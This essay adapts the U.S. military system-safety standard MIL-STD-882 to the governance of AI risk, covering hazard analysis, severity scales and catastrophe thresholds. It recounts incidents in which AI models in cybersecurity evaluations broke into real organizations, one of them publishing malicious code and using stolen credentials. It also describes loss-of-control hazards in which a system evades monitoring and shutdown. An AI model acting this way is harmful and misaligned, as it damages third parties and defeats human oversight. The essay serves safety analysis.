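# MIL-STD-882 and tiered risk acceptance as a model for AI governance

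## What MIL-STD-882 is and what it asks of a program

MIL-STD-882 is the United States military's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering that identifies how equipment could hurt people and reduces that danger, ideally during design. It covers vehicles, aircraft, weapons, infrastructure and software, from the first drawings to disposal. The current version, revision E, dates from May 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in September 2023. Engineers rate each hazard by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The two ratings determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk. A program manager can accept a small risk, but a large one goes to the top acquisition official of the Army, the Navy or whichever part of the Defense Department owns the program. The official must decide before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

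MIL-STD-882 is an appealing model for AI governance because it makes specific people responsible for accepting risks. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of those three has published a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Researchers train a model, other staff test it, and executives set its release date, so if the model then does harm, outsiders may struggle to find out who judged the danger tolerable beforehand. A defense program keeps a log of who made that judgment for each risk, and the greater the risk, the more senior that person must be. The standard is far from a perfect fit for AI, since it was written for hardware and for software that behaves the same way every time.

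### The basic terms

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines terms that every program must use. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or chain of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property, equipment, or the environment. For example, a frayed elevator cable is a hazard, and the elevator falling is a mishap. A mechanism that triggers the hazard, such as rust or overloading, is a causal factor.

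Severity is how much harm a mishap could do, rated in four categories from Catastrophic to Negligible. Probability is how likely the mishap is, rated in five levels from Frequent to Improbable, with a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. If an elevator cable is frayed, for example, the hazard already exists, and probability is the likelihood that the elevator will fall. Risk combines severity and probability, and a table called the risk matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

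### The eight elements, applied to a generator

The process has eight elements. A program normally works through them in order but may go back and repeat some. Suppose the Army is buying a trailer-mounted diesel generator whose fuel hose runs a few centimeters from the hot exhaust.

First, the program manager and the contractor document how they will manage hazards, which technical requirements apply (noise limits, for instance) and how officials will formally accept risks. They also open a hazard tracking system, a log of every hazard and its risk assessments, mitigations and risk acceptances. Both the government and the contractor can access it.

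Second, they identify hazards. The analysis must cover hardware, software, the people who will use the equipment, where they will use it, and mishap records from similar systems. In this case, an engineer reads reports on an older generator and finds that vibration wore through several fuel hoses. The new log entry lists the hazard (a fuel hose beside a hot exhaust), the causal factor (vibration) and the mishap (a fire that kills the operator).

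The third step is to assess the risk. Because the fire could kill someone, its severity is Catastrophic. Judging from the old records, such a fire is likely at some time in the life of a generator, so its probability level is Occasional. The matrix rates this combination as High. This initial risk stays in the log as a fixed baseline.

Fourth, the team identifies possible mitigations and estimates how far each would reduce the risk. The standard ranks mitigations in an order of precedence, from most to least effective:

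1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. The contractor could move the fuel tank so that the hose runs nowhere near the exhaust.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, here with a steel-braided hose.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as a valve that cuts off the fuel when pressure drops.
4. Provide warning devices, such as a heat alarm.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A placard could remind operators to inspect the hose every morning.

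For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. Moving a fuel tank protects even an exhausted soldier who has never read the manual, which a placard cannot do. A hazard can be rated Eliminated only if it has been removed, regardless of how much training or warning the program provides.

Fifth, the program reduces the risk by choosing among these measures on cost, feasibility and effectiveness. Moving the tank would delay the generator by a year, so the program manager chooses the braided hose and the cut-off valve. The manager plans to reduce the fire's probability to Improbable, which would make the risk Medium. That planned level is the target risk.

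Sixth, engineers verify that the measures are in place and validate that they work. They shake a generator on a vibration rig for weeks, then cut a hose to test the valve. The valve closes, but the braided hoses show more wear than anyone expected. This evidence supports a probability rating of Remote but not Improbable. Severity remains Catastrophic because even a small fire could kill someone. Together, these ratings make the risk Serious, one level worse than the target.

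The seventh element is acceptance. The program manager lacks the authority to accept a Serious risk, so the decision goes to the program executive officer, the next official up. The user representative, who speaks for the soldiers exposed to the generator, must formally concur first. A system may need several acceptances over its life, including some before fielding. If soldiers had tried out a prototype with the original hose, that trial would have needed its own acceptance, at the High level. The standard calls the risk of one configuration during one such event an event risk.

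Eighth, the program office manages the risk for as long as the generator is in service. If three hoses burst on units in a desert in the second summer, the office raises the probability to Occasional again, which makes the risk High. The program executive officer's acceptance no longer covers it, so a more senior official has to accept the revised risk.

### Who accepts, and when

Revision E does not itself list the accepting officials. The text of 2012 refers readers to an instruction numbered DoDI 5000.02. The amendment of 2023, Change 1, has a vaguer reference to the "DoDI 5000 series", as the entry for GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), in a commercial catalog of standards, confirms. The member of that series that sets the tiers is the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), on the engineering of defense systems. Its rule is short:

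| Risk level | Who must accept it |
|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive (or the defense acquisition executive, who is senior to all of them) |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer |
| Medium and Low | Program manager |

A program manager runs one program, a program executive officer oversees a group of them, and a component acquisition executive is responsible for acquisition across a military department or agency. When several services share a program, the lead service holds the authority.

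These tiers still apply. *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of instructions, had entries dated as late as August 28, 2026, and showed DoDI 5000.88 with its original November 2020 date and no changes. The Pentagon is turning program executive officers into portfolio acquisition executives, a model that DISA, its information technology agency, has already adopted. Since the instruction refers to an official's level, the new title need not change the tier.

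Both the standard and the instruction require officials to accept the risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. According to a 2012 National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) briefing, revision E dropped the term "residual risk" in response to this rule. The term suggests the risk that remains after the engineers have finished. But a prototype can kill a test crew years before then, so officials must accept the risk at its current level before each test or series of tests.

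The Pentagon has treated this timing as essential. Federal law obliges agencies to use private-sector standards where practical, so a working group of the services' safety offices looked for one to replace MIL-STD-882. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one viable, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010. Its step-by-step method resembled the military one, but the group rejected it in December 2022 because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to obtain approval before exposing people to a hazard.

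### What "acceptable" means

Revision E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition includes no death rate, maximum probability or comparison with the equipment that the new system will replace. A High risk is therefore acceptable if a component acquisition executive accepts it.

The standard uses numbers only to sort risks into levels, and the levels determine only who may accept a risk. For example, a loss of $10 million is enough to make a mishap Catastrophic, and Improbable generally means a probability of less than one in a million. No cell of the matrix marks a risk that nobody may accept. This approach predates revision E. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2016), a later posting of the 2000 text, leaves it to the system's user or customer to define what is acceptable.

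MIL-STD-882 defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Hardly any weapon could meet that definition, and the standard does not require programs to meet it. Where a program cannot eliminate a hazard, it should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

A purely procedural definition has considerable advantages in a military setting. An ejection seat can break a pilot's back, yet a pilot in a burning aircraft will want one. A single numerical ceiling on risk would either forbid equipment like that or be too loose to limit the danger from generators. An official who knows what the equipment is for can weigh the danger against the need. But everything then depends on the official. Two executives could reach opposite decisions from identical evidence about the same fuel hose, and both would have complied.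 An auditor can establish that the wrong person accepted a risk, that the acceptance came too late, or that the engineers used the wrong table, but the standard provides no basis for finding that the risk was too high. Any hard limit has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from laws and regulations, which the standard does not override.

For AI, this matters more than the details of the matrix. A developer that copied the procedure faithfully would know who had accepted each risk, but the procedure would not limit how much risk the developer could accept.

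### Revisions, and the wait for one that covers machine learning

According to Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, the first version appeared in July 1969 and made a system safety program mandatory for everything the Department of Defense bought. Revision A, in 1977, made risk acceptance the standard's organizing idea and added probability to the existing severity categories. Revision B, in 1984, was the first to treat software in some detail, and revision C, in 1993, merged software and hardware analysis.

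Revision D, issued in February 2000 as part of a wider reform of defense purchasing, shortened the standard. It stated what result the government wanted and left the method to the contractor. It also dropped the task descriptions, which were ready-made specifications of particular analyses that an official could write into a contract. Both government and industry wanted them back. Smith expected a new version by the middle of 2009, but revision E did not appear until May 2012. It restored the tasks, though a contractor has to perform only those that the contract names. It also added the probability level Eliminated and a set of practices for software.

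Change 1, dated September 27, 2023, was narrower. A Pentagon action plan on civilian harm had called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch. Hales explains that the amendment therefore defines civilian harm and adds it to the examples of requirements a program may have to meet. The other edits were small.

Revision E's larger omission is machine learning. The Air Force drafted a revision F in January 2021, and Green (2023) quotes its cover letter in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk given in a personal capacity. According to the letter, software safety analysis had for years assumed that software is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, but machine learning had broken that assumption and the guidance in revision E was "woefully lacking".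 The draft added machine learning to the software assurance process, but the matrix and index for grading the criticality of AI functions were unfinished.

That draft never became the standard. The working group that had rejected GEIA-STD-0010 then reviewed revision E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps by October 2024. At that point the group could still recommend revising the standard, canceling it or adopting a private one. If the Pentagon chose revision, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then decide what to leave for a revision G. In 2023, Green had listed analysis and testing tasks for AI among the possible updates, but DeLuca and Vega's 2024 plan did not commit to including them.

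In the meantime, the Pentagon's introductory course on AI system safety combines revision E with separate guidance on machine learning, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe in *Workforce Development*. Revision E was still the working text in the spring of 2026, when the Department of the Air Force cited it with Change 1 in *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated May 1. Because revision E has no guidance on machine learning, anyone applying the standard to an AI model has to supply their own, starting with the first list of hazards.

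## Listing the hazards of an AI model

A hazard that nobody lists never reaches the risk matrix, so no official has to accept its risk. The standard's optional tasks describe how to search for hazards systematically.

### How a program builds its list

The contractor first compiles a preliminary hazard list while the equipment is still a concept. To do this, it looks for dangers inherent in the equipment and reads the records of similar and older systems, including mishap reports, hazard logs and test documents. In the preliminary hazard analysis that follows, the contractor considers twenty possible contributors to a mishap, such as energy sources, human error and mistimed software commands, and gives each hazard an initial risk rating.

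In a functional hazard analysis, analysts divide the system into subsystems and major components, describe what each one does, and ask what would happen if that function were lost, weakened, performed incorrectly or performed at the wrong time. For a truck's brakes, they would consider no braking, weak braking, braking without a command and late braking. They then trace each failure to the mishap it could cause.

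System-of-systems analysis looks for hazards that arise only when several systems work together. A drone and an air-defense battery may each be safe alone, but the battery could shoot down the drone if it cannot recognize the drone's signal. The combined system includes the operators.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a system must perform "a designated function within a stated environment", so to list its hazards, analysts need to know where the system ends, what it is for and where it will operate. These are easy to specify for the diesel generator, which ends at its trailer and cables, makes electricity, and will run in climates the Army can list. They are harder to specify for a general-purpose AI model, which writes poems, software and legal letters for people its developer has never met.

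### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

Records from similar systems are the easiest part of the method to apply to AI, because developers now have some. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which versions of its model, Claude, broke into real organizations. The company found a fourth in August, among records that the first search had missed. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts revealed no other case as severe.

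All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

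The case that most concerns Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. The model set out to publish a malicious software package under a name that its fictional target's computers would install. It needed an email address to publish on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number to register one, failed, and then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to enter the company's database.

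In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognized the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it could not abort its task.

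In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had received false information about their surroundings. It revised that view on September 9, after re-running parts of the episodes with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

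The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A burning generator leaves wreckage and an accident report, but Anthropic found these mishaps only because it looked for them. A hazard list based on past AI incidents will therefore be only as good as developers' searches of their own records.

### Where the system ends

The choice of system boundary determines which hazards an analyst will find. The Department of the Army's *System Safety Management Guide* (2008) gives the example of a tank engine that stops. If the system is the engine, the stoppage could be catastrophic because the whole system is lost. If the system is the tank, the stoppage may be much less serious, unless the engine also powers the brakes.

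If the system is the trained model alone, the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests lies outside it. If the system includes the test environment, functional analysis should find the connection quickly, because one of the environment's functions is to contain the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its single layer of defense. In its wider security work, the company had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

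Functional analysis works well on the parts around a model, such as filters, monitors and isolated test environments. It is of little use on the model itself, because training adjusts billions of parameters together and no engineer assigns one group of them to chemistry and another to honesty. The analyst therefore has no list of components and their functions to work through.

A correct description of the environment helps, but it does not remove the hazard. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions online.

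### Khlaaf's case for a stated use

The lack of a stated use is harder to fix. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that it makes the risk assessment of general models "intractable". The source and consequences of a harm depend on where people use the model, and a general model has too many applications to assess them all. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general.

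Khlaaf's remedy comes from automated driving, where engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as highways in clear weather. She would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of an AI model. The assessor chooses a field, such as health or law, and considers combinations of the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the organization's assets. In one of her sample entries, a doctor uses a skin-cancer classifier whose training images underrepresent some groups of patients, and it may miss a cancer in a patient with darker skin. Khlaaf recommends basing these assessments on MIL-STD-882E, which she had already helped adapt for OpenAI's code-writing model Codex.

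A developer of general models could reply that customers invent uses faster than anyone can assess them. Some of the worst hazards also have little to do with the intended use. A homework tutor and a customer-service bot built on the same model might give a terrorist the same instructions. Separate assessments of each use would list that hazard hundreds of times and still miss every undeclared use.

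The Army's guide has a rule for general-purpose parts that could answer this objection. When a program installs equipment that the government has already fielded, such as a standard radio, it can normally treat the equipment's known hazards as acceptable. It needs to reassess them if the new environment exceeds the one the equipment was designed for, or makes an accident materially more likely or more severe. Similarly, an AI developer could assess the hazards that a model brings to every product, and a company building a medical product on that model could assess the hazards its product adds.

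But a radio has a design environment to compare with the new one. A weaker version of Khlaaf's demand therefore still applies, and the developer must at least state which tools, internet access and safeguards the model had when the developer assessed it. Anthropic now asks for something similar in hacking tests. Every prompt should specify the permitted targets, actions and networks, and testers should confirm that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation. A hazard analysis of one such test is feasible. For a chatbot open to the public, the developer needs both a general list of hazards and a list for each configuration it offers.

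### Whether misuse is a mishap

The standard defines a mishap as unintentional harm without specifying whose intention matters. The question rarely comes up for a generator, since the military police would deal with a soldier who set fire to one on purpose. With AI, the customer, the developer or, arguably, the AI system itself could intend the harm.

If the customer's intention determines what counts as a mishap, deliberate misuse does not count. The log would then omit bioweapons, fraud and every cyberattack that a customer ordered, and leave them to security staff. Such misuse already occurs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas, including biological misuse. Some safety engineers do separate misuse from safety. Green lists the abuse of machine learning among issues "related to safety",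 alongside privacy and fairness. Khlaaf instead defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, which would make a model that helps a poisoner a safety problem.

If the developer's intention decides what counts as a mishap, misuse is included because the developer did not want the attack. This reading excludes harm the developer intends. If a company sells a model for offensive hacking and the model disables a target's computers as designed, the damage would not belong in the hazard log, even though Khlaaf insists that safety must cover harm from a system's intended function.

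The standard's one exception to its rule about intention is that environmental damage from a planned event counts as a mishap. The definition makes no such exception for injuries to people, and Hales lists no change on this point in the 2023 amendment on civilian harm.

Counting the AI system's own intention would have perverse results. The case for leaving a harm out of the log would grow stronger the more deliberately the model caused it, and a takeover by a scheming AI would not count as a mishap. Classification would also depend on what the model believed. Under Anthropic's July account, Mythos 5 attacked real computers by mistake, so the intrusion was a mishap. The September account makes that doubtful, although the victims suffered the same harm.

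It makes more sense to treat the AI system as part of the equipment and its choices as causal factors, since the standard already covers software that acts autonomously. Harm to the AI itself could then enter the log only as damage to property, which would exclude any interests the system might have. The most useful rule for a developer's log is to count any harm the developer did not intend, even if someone else intended it. The developer would have to write that rule down, because the standard does not settle the question.

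### Looking for unsafe control actions

Many hazard analyses start from a part that breaks. In Anthropic's tests, the network carried traffic and PyPI accepted an upload, both as designed. The problem came from how people, software and a persistent model interacted.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. It grew out of a theory that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety is a property of a whole system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

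1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the boundary within which the analysts have some control.
2. Draw the control structure. A controller, which can be a person, an organization or a program, directs a process and receives feedback from it. The controller relies on a process model, its picture of what is going on.
3. Identify control actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
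4. Work out why a controller might take them, for example because feedback is missing or the process model is wrong.

Laurence Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Each has a counterpart in a hacking test:

- **The controller does not act.** Staff leave the internet connection open.
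- **The action itself is dangerous.** The AI agent publishes malicious code on a real website.
- **The action comes too early, too late or out of order.** A reviewer halts the run after other computers have installed the code.
- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** A monitor watches the first hour of a run that continues for 34.

In the fourth step, analysts ask why staff would leave the connection open. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the company and its partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, so their process model was wrong, and nobody tested the connection before the runs. The obvious safety requirement is to check the connection before every run. Anthropic adopted this requirement in August, but an STPA could have produced it before the first intrusion.

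Mutuel's office uses STPA to supplement the eight elements. The analysis identifies hazards in their operational context and the causal factors behind unsafe actions, and it produces requirements and test cases. None of STPA's four steps assigns a severity category or a probability level, so the program still has to rate, reduce and accept each risk. When the office tried STPA on drones launched from Army aircraft, it found missing interfaces and produced tests that spanned engineering disciplines. Mutuel does not consider STPA a complete solution for AI. The office's example does not list hostile actors among the stakeholders whose losses the analysis should prevent, though its diagrams include them as threats.

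Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automated insulin controller and image generators. The basic steps carried over, but the analysts had to adapt them to models that are opaque, autonomous or capable of very complex outputs. Opacity is a particular problem in the fourth step, where analysts must describe the controller's process model. In its July report, Anthropic inferred what Claude believed from the model's written reasoning, and later regretted making such strong claims on that basis.

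### Three log entries

The Army's guide requires each hazard statement to have one source, one mechanism and one outcome. The source is the activity or condition from which harm could come, the mechanism is what triggers the harm, and the outcome is the harm itself. Three AI hazards could enter a developer's log as follows:

| Hazard | Source | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | An AI agent performs a hacking exercise in a test environment with an unnoticed internet connection | The agent treats a real outside system as part of the simulation and breaks into it | An outside organization loses data and has to repair its systems |
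| Bioweapon | The public can use a model with expert knowledge of biology | A malicious user gets past the safeguards and obtains decisive help towards a biological weapon | The weapon kills a large number of people |
| Loss of control | A highly capable AI system has broad access to computers and pursues goals that its developer did not intend | The system evades monitoring and shutdown and escapes human direction | Irreversible harm worldwide |

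A hazard statement with several sources, mechanisms or outcomes covers several hazards, and each needs its own entry. The outside-intrusion entry fits Mythos 5, but the mechanism was different for Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. The British test had a different source because its internet access was deliberate. Separate entries matter because a sealed network would prevent an accidental connection but would not help with a test that needs the internet.

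The bioweapon entry belongs in the log only if misuse counts as a mishap. The loss-of-control entry can be included even though it describes something that has never happened. The standard's definition of a hazard includes potential conditions, and the Army's guide treats a potential hazard as real once someone has identified it. Loss of control needs its own entry because Anthropic found that the models in its tests stuck to their assigned task and did not try to evade oversight, and a model that resisted shutdown would call for different safeguards.

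Loss of control is also the least precise of the three. An AI system might copy itself to outside computers, sabotage its monitors or persuade staff to give it more access, and under the Army's rule each of these would be a separate hazard. A developer can list the routes its staff have thought of, but it has no mishap records from which to learn about the others.

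## Rating severity when the worst outcome is human extinction

After logging a hazard, analysts rate the worst harm that a resulting mishap could credibly cause. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
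| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

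Catastrophic is the highest severity category in MIL-STD-882. It covers both a generator fire that kills its operator and an event that kills all eight billion people alive, although the death tolls differ by almost ten orders of magnitude.

### Why the scale stops at one death

Capping severity at Catastrophic causes few problems for weapons programs. A faulty vehicle can kill its crew and a fire aboard an aircraft carrier could kill thousands, but few equipment failures could do worse. Nuclear weapons are an exception, and the Pentagon has separate safety rules for them. A hazard that could kill one soldier can already go to the most senior official who accepts risks. The low threshold also protects individuals, because if Catastrophic began at 100 deaths, a program could put the loss of a helicopter crew in a lower category.

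Officials can also see more than the severity category. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) requires engineers to report "projected losses" for every Serious or High risk. They multiply the flying hours in a chosen period by the mishap rate and by the loss per mishap, measured in lives, aircraft or money. Suppose a fault destroys an aircraft once in every 100,000 flying hours. A 100-hour test program has about a one in a thousand chance of losing an aircraft, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one annually. The severity category is the same in both cases, but the projected losses show the difference to the official who signs.

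### Rating the three example hazards

The outside-intrusion hazard could fall anywhere on the severity scale. If an AI agent breaks into a small company's systems and the cleanup costs $60,000, the mishap is Negligible. Under the standard, monetary loss includes the cost of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, environmental cleanup and liabilities, injuries and illness, and known fines. A $12 million fine over exposed customer records would make the intrusion Catastrophic even if nobody were hurt.

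Losses could be much larger than the modest damage in the incidents of 2026. In 2017 Russian attackers spread malicious code called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The severity rating therefore depends on which systems the agent could reach, and the damage in the 2026 incidents is a poor guide to it.

The bioweapon and loss-of-control hazards are both Catastrophic because each could kill at least one person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concentrates on loss of control because it could cause human extinction, but the standard gives that outcome the same severity rating as the $12 million fine.

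The cap also hides progress in reducing the harm from the worst mishaps. The standard recognizes mitigations that make a mishap less severe, but if better vaccine stockpiles cut the potential death toll of an engineered pandemic from ten million to ten thousand, the severity category would not change. A developer could lower the risk rating only by making the attack less likely.

Some versions of loss of control do not fit the scale. If AI systems took permanent control of governments and companies without injuring anyone or damaging anything, people would lose the ability to direct their own future, but this would not be a mishap under the standard's definition.

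### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI adapted the scale in 2022 for Codex, its code-writing model. The company's analysts were less worried about extinction than about harms that the military categories omit, such as discrimination and manipulation (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, 2022).

They first tested what Codex could do, because a risk assessment normally presumes that engineers know a system's abilities and failure modes, and for Codex nobody did. The model coped with two or three interacting variables but struggled with four or more. It wrote poor code for tasks in which several processes run at once, and it did best when a single function could solve the problem. The analysts then looked for hazards in six areas, including applications, alignment (whether the model does what the user intends) and economic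 effects. They rated the hazards on a new scale:

| Category | Codex criteria |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability; direct harm; loss of the system; irreversible significant damage to the environment |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in the hospital; consequential errors affecting many people; reversible significant environmental damage |
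| Major | Injury to a few people, or consequential errors affecting them; reversible moderate environmental damage |
| Minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

The revision removed the dollar thresholds and drew its new entries from a list of four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and consequential error. The definition of "direct harm" covers psychological injury, property damage, infringement of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures, and one example is abusive output that makes someone suffer. Read literally, the scale rates a single distressed user as Catastrophic but an injury to a few people as Major. The revision thus extended Catastrophic to less severe harms and still had no category above it.

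The analysts combined severity with the standard's probability levels in a risk index. Unlike the military matrix, the index had a band of risks that nobody could accept: Catastrophic hazards rated Occasional or higher, Critical hazards rated Probable or higher, and Major hazards rated Frequent. Staff had to stop operations and fix these problems immediately. Upper management could accept or reject risks in the next band, such as a Catastrophic hazard rated Remote. A Catastrophic hazard rated Improbable needed only a management review, and Minor hazards rated Occasional or lower needed no review. Under this index, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would have been acceptable after the same review as an equal chance of one death.

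One published entry covers the hazard that Codex could write code that disadvantaged some groups, for instance by assuming that gender is binary. The analysts rated its severity Critical and its likelihood Probable, an unacceptable combination under the index. They expected usage policies, blocked outputs and better data to reduce the likelihood to Occasional, at which point upper management could accept the risk. They gave the same ratings, before and after controls, to the hazard that Codex would add bugs to code that already had some.

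In the remaining entry, malicious groups use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. The analysts rated the severity Catastrophic but the likelihood Improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. They expected limits on usage and on the generation of helper functions to lower the severity from Catastrophic to Major. That reduction is hard to follow, since a cap on requests might lower the chance of someone building a weapon but would not make the weapon less deadly.

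Khlaaf and colleagues admitted that quantitative data and analysis were not always available because such models were new. They instead used the standard's verbal probability levels, informed by their tests of Codex. They also said that how far each control would reduce the risk was an open question. They therefore judged the improvement from Probable to Occasional without measuring it.

In 2023, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf criticized the framework she had led work on. She wrote that it was "unclear" how to put such an assessment into practice across many applications, especially for general-purpose models, and that the hazard areas were too broad to guide a systematic search. She responded with the separate assessments for each intended use described earlier, but kept the severity categories with some changes. A Critical rating no longer required hospitalization,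 and loss of assets counted at every level, while death remained the threshold for Catastrophic.

### Ways to extend the scale

The simplest extension is to add severity categories based on death toll. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the chains of events that could cause an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. Because AI has little accident history, they recommend estimating in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise figures. Their scale has six levels of severity, the lowest starting at one death and the highest at 500 million. On this scale, the vaccine stockpile that saves millions of lives would change the rating. The top level still groups 500 million deaths with eight billion, but the largest toll in it is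 16 times the smallest, instead of billions of times.

Death tolls do not capture every harm, however. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level scale covering ten areas of harm. The top level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The researchers concede that these may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

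Another approach is to rate scope and severity separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rates severity by how badly an event affects each victim, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms "imperceptible", "endurable" and "crushing". Scope is how many people the event affects and, in Bostrom's version, whether it reaches later generations. A single death and extinction are both crushing, but the death is personal in scope, while extinction affects everyone and all later generations.

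A rating for irreversibility would fit the military standard well, because its severity table already separates Catastrophic from Critical environmental damage by whether the damage can be reversed. The same test would cover a bloodless AI takeover if the developer applied it to human institutions and widened the definition of a mishap. But the risk matrix has room for only one severity rating, so someone must decide how to combine the score for irreversibility with the scores for other harms. For example, they would have to decide whether a reversible disaster that kills a million people is worse than a permanent dictatorship that kills a thousand.

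A developer could instead take extinction off the scale and forbid anyone to accept the risk. This has moral appeal, and it would set the hard limit that MIL-STD-882 lacks. But if the ban applied at any probability above zero, a developer that admitted the hazard could not release a model until it had proved extinction impossible, which no one knows how to do. Staff would then have a strong incentive to leave the hazard out of the log or mark it Eliminated. A workable ban needs a maximum probability, which puts extinction back on the scale under a stricter rule.

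The choice of measure affects the rating on any severity scale. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standardized scales covering deaths, property damage and economic disruption. It also points out that people may tolerate quite different risks if the scale measures quality of life instead of lives lost.

### Catastrophe thresholds in law and company policy

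AI laws and company frameworks have mostly set their thresholds far above one death. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

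The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum death toll for "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used thresholds of the same size.

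Each of these thresholds treats a number of casualties and a sum of money as equally serious, so dividing one by the other shows how they trade off:

| Threshold | Casualties | Money | Money per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, Catastrophic | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
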